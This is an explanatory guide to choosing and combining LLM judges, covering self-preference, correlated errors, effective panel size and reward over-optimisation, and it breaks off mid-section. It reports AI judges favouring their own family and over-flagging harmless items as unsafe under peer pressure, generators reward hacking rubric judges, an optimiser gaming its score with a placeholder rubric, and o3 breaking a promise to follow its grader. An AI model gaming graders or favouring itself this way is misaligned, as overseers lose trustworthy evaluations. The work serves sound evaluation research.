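Evaluators don't always favor their own model. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations of how parts of a neural network work. GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions an average of 0.48, while Gemini gave them 0.58. On a second measure, each judge scored its own model slightly higher, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

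### Why a different brand is not enough

On one leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both answered about 22% of the multiple-choice questions incorrectly, and chose the same wrong option in 99.87% of those cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Anyone choosing an evaluator by company name would have treated Writer's model as an independent judge of Google's.

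Developers may also train on a competitor's outputs without saying so. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

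These are accusations by competitors. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry expert who called a similar accusation by Anthropic against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's AI development. An evaluation team can leave the dispute unsettled, record the relation between Claude and these companies' models as uncertain, and avoid using either as the only judge of the other.

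A shared base model can have a similar effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that judge descriptions of images. When four models built on Qwen judged one another, the judge favoured the other model in nine of the 12 pairings.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Since a model's history is often secret, it helps to compare behaviour directly. The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

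CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over a set of multiple-choice questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would achieve. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options,

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

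The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option. The full version replaces accuracy with the average probability each model gives to the correct option.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

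Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation could reflect quality, since good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and still significant for all nine.

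For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but a judge without a reference answer could produce it by accepting mistakes that it would also make. Giving the judge a reference answer should therefore reduce the problem, as it did in the experiments by Krumdick and colleagues.

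### Which models share mistakes

Kim and colleagues looked for traits that predict shared mistakes between models. They used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's HELM with 71, and measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options, and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with about 13% for random choices.

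On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

Accurate models might share more mistakes because they get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss are more likely to have one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, which their measure ignores. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since every model that answered correctly would appear to make the same error.

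Work published in 2026 suggests that models from different providers still tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* used newer models, and in one test all 15 were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions. Shared failures were more common than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model from each provider.

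*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether choosing another family helps by comparing how 15 open models from five families judged the same true and false claims. This comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were from the same family.

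### A procedure for choosing the judge

1. **Use a program where one can do the job.** A script can check whether an answer to the chest-pain question contains "119". It can't tell whether the answer says to call immediately, so that part still needs a judge.
2. **Write a lineage record for each candidate.** It should list the developer, the base model, who wrote the training answers, and whose preferences shaped the model. Trace the training answers back at least two generations. Write "unknown" where the developer doesn't say, since a blank can look like a clean record.
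3. **Exclude close relatives of every generator in the comparison.** A judge that is unrelated to the company's model but related to a competitor's would favour the competitor.
4. **Measure overlap on a labelled sample.** Have experts mark answers from the generator and from other models. Then count how many of the wrong answers each candidate judge passes.
5. **Choose among the candidates that are competent at the task.** Set a minimum accuracy before looking at the results.

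Suppose the company fine-tuned its medical model from an open base model, using answers written by an OpenAI model. Its lineage records might lead to these decisions:

| Candidate | Base model | Who wrote its training answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister model | Same as the generator's | The same OpenAI model | Exclude |
| Judge P, from another company | Different | The same OpenAI model | Exclude |
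| Judge Q, from another company | Different | Unknown | Keep, but test carefully |
| Judge R, from another company | Different | Physicians | Keep |

In the fourth step, suppose Judge Q passes 30 of the generator's 100 wrong answers but 15 of 100 from other models. This could be favouritism, or the generator's mistakes could be harder to spot. The other candidates help distinguish these explanations. If Judge R also passes about 30 of the generator's wrong answers and 15 of the others, the generator's mistakes are probably harder to spot. If Judge R passes about 15 of each, Judge Q probably shares the generator's errors. With only 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval around 30% runs from about 21% to 39%, so small differences between candidates are weak evidence.

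Overall accuracy can hide such failures. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate. Among other measures, Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* suggests balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. The judge that passes everything would score 50%.

The judge should also be at least as accurate as the generator if it has to rely on its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that when the judge model's answers served as the answer key, scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones.

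### When the unrelated judge is weaker

The most accurate evaluator is sometimes from the same model family as the system it judges. On the code tests, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, compared with 77% for Gemma 27B, but GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 20, while Gemma's was about 1. Which evaluator is better depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Suppose the purpose is to compare GPT-5 with an unrelated rival. Each model's code faces 1,000 tests and really passes 800. The following error rates are invented, but they give accuracies and ratios close to the real ones:

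| | Strong, related judge | Weak, unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's failed tests wrongly passed | 20% | 25% |
| Rival's failed tests wrongly passed | 1% | 25% |
| Successful tests wrongly failed | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5's score | 840 | 690 |
| Rival's score | 802 | 690 |

The strong judge's scores are more accurate, but it rates GPT-5 higher when the two models are tied. The weak judge's scores are far off for both models, but it correctly finds a tie. It would also shrink a real difference between the models by almost half, so the team would need more than four times as many tests to detect it. The extra tests would be expensive, but they would reduce random error. With the strong judge, more tests would only make the false result look more certain.

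Now suppose the purpose is to catch false medical claims before patients see them. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the generator and a related judge each accept 10% of false claims, and the correlation is 0.36, both models will accept the same 4.2% of false claims. With an unrelated judge that also accepts 10%, and a correlation of 0.26, this overlap falls to 3.3%. But if the unrelated judge accepts 20%, the overlap rises to 5.1%, and the related judge is the better choice. The two judges are about equally good when the unrelated one accepts 15%.

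These correlations come from models judging fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers, which would favour the unrelated judge. A team should therefore put its own measurements into the formula.

A stronger judge from the same model family is also easier to defend when it is equally related to every system compared. *User as Code* (2026) compared seven systems that help an AI agent remember facts about its user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and judged the answers for all seven, so any bias towards Gemini's style would have helped every system. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged the answers, the rankings did not change on either benchmark.

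The same defence wouldn't work for a developer that wants to claim that its model beats a competitor's. If no unrelated judge is good enough for that comparison, the developer should give an unrelated judge reference answers or pay experts to grade. Any team that uses a related judge should disclose the relation and have an unrelated judge or an expert regrade a random sample.

### Default judges in evaluation tools

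A team that doesn't choose a judge may get a related one by default. The built-in graders in Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), use the model the user has specified for grading or, failing that, the one assigned to the "grader" role. If neither is set, they use the model under test, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. Setting the role to `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` makes Inspect produce an error in that case instead.

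Promptfoo, another testing tool, chooses a default judge based on which companies' credentials it finds on the user's system. A team that has credentials only for the developer whose model it is testing is therefore likely to get a judge from that developer. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* also warns that `defaultTest.provider`, which sets the model under test, makes that model the judge unless the user names another. The safest arrangement is to put the model under test in the top-level `providers` list and name the judge in `defaultTest.options.provider`.

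Other tools have a fixed default judge, which is a problem only when the generator comes from the same model family. DeepEval's *OpenAI* page gives GPT-5.4 as the default for all its metrics, and Google Cloud's evaluation service uses a Gemini model. Microsoft's *Grader* page gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default for its Vally tool, so a Microsoft product can use an Anthropic judge to grade an Anthropic model's answers. Databricks describes its default only as a model that it hosts, and says its judges may use outside services, including OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. A team can't complete a lineage record from that description, so it should specify a judge and save the exact version with the results.

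## Counting the independent votes in a panel of evaluators

When no single judge is both unrelated to the generator and accurate enough, an evaluation team can have several judges vote, in the hope that the others will outvote one judge's mistakes. This works only if the judges make different mistakes, and measurements published in 2026 suggest that 32 LLM judges can provide about as much information as two independent ones.

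### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each juror has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right one, and the jurors err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger jury, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

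For three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time. Voting also doesn't help when the judges always make the same mistakes, because three judges with 70% accuracy are then no more accurate together than each is alone.

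In 2024, Verga and colleagues applied the idea to LLM judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed using a panel of smaller models from different developers instead of one large judge. Their panels did better than a single large judge across six datasets, and panels have since become a common precaution.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such a panel is. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and their most common label counted as correct.

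The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges who would carry the same information as the panel. To derive it, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict, and let v be the variance of that score (a measure of how much it varies from item to item). If k judges err independently, the variance of their average score is v/k. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance is larger:

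v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

An independent panel of n judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0, the panel counts as k independent votes, and when r is 1 it counts as one. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise n above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The same 1/r limit applies when a developer averages the scores of several reward models.

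Kohli then simulated how accurate the vote would have been if judges with the same individual error patterns had erred independently. The last column of the table comes from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
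| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The vote fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and the best single judge matched or beat the vote every time. This is consistent with the results of Verga and colleagues, who, according to Kohli, compared their panels with the average judge. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the vote improved on the average judge. A team needs labelled items to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel is a reasonable protection against picking a bad judge.

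People appeared to be more independent than the models. Ten human labels, sampled for each item, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But this comparison favours people, because their most common answer counts as correct by definition. Most of the people therefore could not agree on the same wrong answer, as all the models could.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone, and another gives more weight to judges that did well on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

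### What a new family adds, compared with a new prompt

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a larger panel at Amazon to check product data. They gave seven models from different developers three different prompts each, making 21 judges. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The panel judged 12,726 descriptions in four languages.

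The errors of one model under two prompts had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models. The average over all pairs was 0.36, so the panel of 21 judges was equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, the seven models with one prompt each would be equivalent to 2.3 votes, so the other 14 judges together added about 0.3 of a vote.

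Accuracy followed the same pattern. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average. Three prompts for one model raised this to 89.9%, while three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that the errors in repeated votes by the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

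The table shows what five votes would be worth at each of these correlations. They come from different tasks, so the order is more reliable than the exact values:

| What differs between the votes | Error correlation | Effective number for five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same model and prompt, sampled again) | 0.66 to 0.97 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| The prompt | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| The model, but not the developer | 0.44 | 1.8 |
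| The developer | 0.34 to 0.39 | 2.0 to 2.1 |

The values in the last two rows are close, and an average hides large differences between pairs of judges. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and the least correlated was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. An average group of seven was equivalent to 2.09. The selected group had fewer because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

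The most accurate judges therefore don't always make the best panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models out of 32 and replaced at most two members. The best replacements made the vote 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and increased a related measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The models removed ranked first to sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. A team that tries this should confirm the gain on items it didn't use to choose the panel.

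### Hard items and ambiguous labels

Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges have no blind spots in common. Suppose half the items are easy, with a 10% error rate for every judge, and half are hard, with a 50% error rate. Within each half, the judges err independently. Across all the items, their errors still have a correlation of 0.19, because a mistake by one judge suggests the item is hard. Nine such judges would be worth only 3.6 independent votes.

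To see how much of the correlation came from difficulty, Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explains little of it. But some items may be easy for people and hard for every model, and the test can't distinguish these from a shared blind spot, though both are equally bad for a team that has to rely on the vote.

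A more serious doubt is that the method treats the most popular label as the only correct one. If 60 people choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, the method counts a judge that chooses the second as wrong, although nearly a third of people agree with it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" label.

Li, Yu and Li avoided this problem by comparing the panel's votes with the full spread of human labels. The 32 models reproduced that spread as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when only the most common label counted. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most four people. Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so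 ambiguity can't explain that result either.

Most of these tasks ask for one of two or three fixed labels, whereas a judge of medical advice has to weigh a whole answer. There is less evidence on such grading, but it points the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of several judges wasn't clearly better than the best judge's score on any of seven sets of rubric-graded material. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tested judgments of plausibility, a vote among the six better judges scored nine points below the best of them on one group of 30 items. All 11 judges in the study got the same five of those items wrong, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors.

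The Amazon study is the main counterexample. Its full panel was right 95.2% of the time and its best single judge 92.1%. But the panel's votes helped determine which answers counted as right. For 89% of the descriptions, the panel's vote matched the label already in the product data. The team accepted those labels without review, so the panel was automatically scored as right. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93% and could raise or lower the best judge's. The panel may still be better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

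### Why unanimity proves less than it seems

On MNLI, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli's simulation predicted that nine independent judges of typical accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

This matters for the common practice of accepting unanimous verdicts and reviewing only the disagreements. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested it with three small models that had to accept or reject factual claims. Half of the claims were true, and the other half had a number changed to make them false. In some arrangements the same judges looked again at certain claims, this time with a trusted reference text:

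| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if at least two judges accept | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Accept only if all three accept | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Follow unanimous verdicts, and check disagreements against the reference | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Check every majority acceptance against the reference | 0% | 58.1% |
| Check every claim against the reference | 0% | 100% |

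Reviewing the disagreements rescued many true claims, but it couldn't catch the one-fifth of false claims that all three judges had accepted. On a set of false claims from the same experiment, all of which a stronger model could detect, the judges were unanimous in accepting a claim about three times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

The zeros are a best case, because each reference directly contradicted the changed number. The result mostly held in a harder test with larger models and scientific claims. The panel accepted 44 of 190 false claims by majority vote, 21 of them unanimously. Checking the accepted claims against the abstracts of the relevant papers reduced the 44 to two. References can also distract a judge. When the false claims contradicted themselves, giving the judges a reference for every claim raised the share they accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%.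 It is therefore safer to use the reference to overturn acceptances and let the panel's original rejections stand.

Unanimity is more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. In the Amazon study, the expert checked 100 labels that all 21 judges had supported and overturned none. A second annotator, who couldn't see the judges' votes, also overturned none. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, well below 9.1%. One likely reason for the lower rate is that the product description contained the evidence the judges needed.

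### Judges that see one another's verdicts

The leaking prompt discussed earlier told the judge that two other graders had already passed the answer. Information like this can make a panel much less reliable because it biases every judge in the same direction. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models label material from six datasets as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message from six invented peers.

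When the models judged alone, their majority vote wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless items as unsafe. The rate rose to 43% when they judged again and the peers said only that they abstained. When the peers all called the item unsafe, the majority flagged every harmless item in all six datasets, including a question about the best way to gut a fish. The average model flagged 87.5% of them, so voting increased the error rate.

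When a model had disagreed with its peers, it switched to their verdict 75% of the time if that verdict was "unsafe", but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". Peer influence on a panel that grades medical answers could therefore depend on which verdict its judges treat as the cautious one.

All six models are fairly old, and the peers were lines of text in the prompt rather than real judges. Among newer models, GPT-4.1-mini changed 8% to 20% of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 12% to 58%. Telling a model afterwards to think independently helped only partly, reversing 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model with enough cases to measure.

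A judge can also be influenced by the discussion that often precedes an answer when several AI agents work together. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) had judges rate the same answers with and without the comments that the answering model had read. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the comments were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. Four of the five other judges tested on the same questions, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse. A team should therefore look at each judge's scores as well as the panel's average.

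### Running a panel

For the company with the medical model, a panel could work as follows:

1. **Measure the correlation first.** Have each candidate judge mark the same labelled answers, and calculate r for every pair. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 items. If two candidates nearly always fail together, the second one is a waste of money.
2. **Use one judge per family.** Two judges from one family would give its shared preferences two votes, and *Who Judges Matters* found that a panel's mix of families changes which answers win. Three to five judges are usually enough. On MNLI, five were worth 1.96 votes on average and all nine were worth 2.18.
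3. **Collect the votes separately.** Give each judge a new conversation containing the blinded task description and the answer, with no other verdicts and no record of any discussion behind the answer. Save every vote before anyone combines them.
4. **Fix the combining rule in advance.** A simple majority is adequate for comparing two models. For a dangerous error, such as advice to wait with chest pain, one judge's objection should be enough to send the answer to a physician.
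5. **Send disagreements to people.** On MNLI, the vote was right only 63.1% of the time when the judges weren't unanimous. If there are too many disagreements to review, start with the closest votes. In the Amazon study, the winning label had the support of less than 70% of the judges in only 11% of cases. The reviewers shouldn't see how the judges voted.
6. **Audit a random sample of unanimous verdicts.** If 9% of them are wrong, a physician who checks 50 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error. If only 2% are wrong, the same sample would contain no errors about 36% of the time, and the physician would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

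## Giving generator and evaluator separate reward functions

Judges on a panel can come from different model families, read a blinded prompt and vote separately, and still share the generator's objective. Whether they do depends on what each model was rewarded for during training, and a lineage record shows only part of that.

### Paying for approval and paying for accuracy

A reward function is the rule that gives a model points during training, and training shifts the model towards whatever earned the most. Suppose that 60% of the medical model's answers are good, and that the company gives both the generator and the evaluator a point whenever the evaluator approves an answer. The evaluator then earns the maximum by approving everything. If the company instead gives the evaluator a point for each correct verdict, approving everything no longer pays:

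| What the evaluator does | Points per answer if paid for approval | Points per answer if paid for being right |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Judges with 90% accuracy | 0.58 | 0.9 |

The generator still earns a point for each approval, so the two models now have different reward functions. This also gives the generator a reason to improve. If a share g of its answers is good, and the evaluator is right about 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones, the generator earns

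0.9g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.1 + 0.8g

Raising g from 60% to 70% increases this from 0.58 to 0.66 points per answer. If the evaluator approves everything, the generator earns one point per answer, whatever it writes.

Rewarding the evaluator for plain accuracy stops working once the generator is very good. If 95% of the answers are good, an evaluator that approves everything earns 0.95, while one that judges carefully and is right 90% of the time earns 0.9. Rewarding balanced accuracy, the measure suggested earlier for choosing a judge, avoids this problem.

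*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real evaluator whose accuracy score improved after it stopped producing ratings. An LLM judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second LLM rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own 4s and 5s. The system therefore adopted the placeholder.

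An accuracy reward also needs a source of correct verdicts, such as physicians' labels or a program. If the company takes these verdicts from the reward model that trains the generator, the evaluator is rewarded for agreeing with that reward model, and the generator and evaluator no longer have separate objectives.

### How the two objectives become one

The most direct way to lose an evaluator's independence is to train the generator against a reward model and then report the same reward model's scores as evidence of quality. Gehrmann connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

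A developer can also train the generator and evaluator side by side. If it updates both every week from the same user ratings, both models increasingly favor whatever users like, such as reassurance, and the evaluator's scores rise even if the advice gets worse.

A model that grades itself during training rewards the mistakes it can't recognise. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o, judging without a reference answer, did little better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. Training on such judgments would reinforce many of the wrong answers.

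The generator and evaluator can converge even without training if they share a conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024), a language model revised essays using feedback from a judge that was the same model under a different prompt. The judge's scores drifted from human ratings over repeated revisions, and the size of the drift depended on how much of the conversation the two roles shared. The models tested are now old, but the arrangement is still common in agents that check and revise their own work.

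Wahi's system deliberately keeps some of this risk. The model that drafts changes stays in one conversation while it revises a rejected draft, so that it can learn from the objections. Wahi acknowledges that this can also lead the model to write drafts that suit the grader instead of the task. The system therefore allows only three attempts before it abandons the change, and a failed mechanical check overrides the grader's approval. For the medical model, a simpler safeguard is the rule for panels, which requires a new conversation for every verdict.

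### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a generator against an imperfect evaluator usually helps at first, because the easiest way to score higher is to make real improvements, such as adding a missing warning. Once the generator has made those, the easiest way to gain more points may be to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. This is called over-optimisation, when the training score keeps rising while true quality falls.

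Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for the truth, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and optimised answers against those. In the simplest version, a generator writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality roughly followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

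Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β, even though the training score is still rising.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reports the same pattern with LLM judges and written rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to mark its answers against rubrics and supply the reward. Every 20 training steps, they had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. Claude's grades were never used as a reward. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions,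 Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The reward on the training questions averaged 98% over the last 200 steps. A developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the model was almost perfect.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted the judge's mistakes directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with one judge and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the results every 25 steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

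exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that training has fitted to its mistakes.

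The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. In about a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. In others, the judge accepted a point that the answer only implied, or a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. For the medical model, a criterion such as "tells the patient to stop the drug and call a doctor" would be safer split in two.

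### Averaging several reward models

One response is to train against an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models by taking their average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Suppose three reward models give an honest answer 6, 7 and 6, and a padded answer deserves a 4. If only one model overrates padding, the padded answer might get 9, 4 and 4, and the honest answer scores higher under either rule. If all three overrate padding, the padded answer might get 9, 9 and 8, and neither rule corrects the error.

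Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Models with the same pretraining represent text in much the same way, so they can agree with the preference data equally well and still make the same mistake about an unusual answer. Training steers the generator towards unusual answers. Correlated errors limit the effective number of judges in the same way.

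Yang and colleagues tested a method that is similar to the ensemble but needs less compute. It removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so no single criterion is always available to exploit. It scores all answers to a question on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. In the last 200 training steps, removing about half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions.

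The method slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The same judge marks every subset of the criteria, so varying the subset can't correct a mistake that the judge makes on all of them.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A generator can exploit an evaluator through narrow habits, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary. It could also learn a more general strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking: working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developer intends.

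Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The measure was the difference in behaviour:

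gap = rate(grader favours X, leadership opposes it) − rate(leadership favours X, grader opposes it)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

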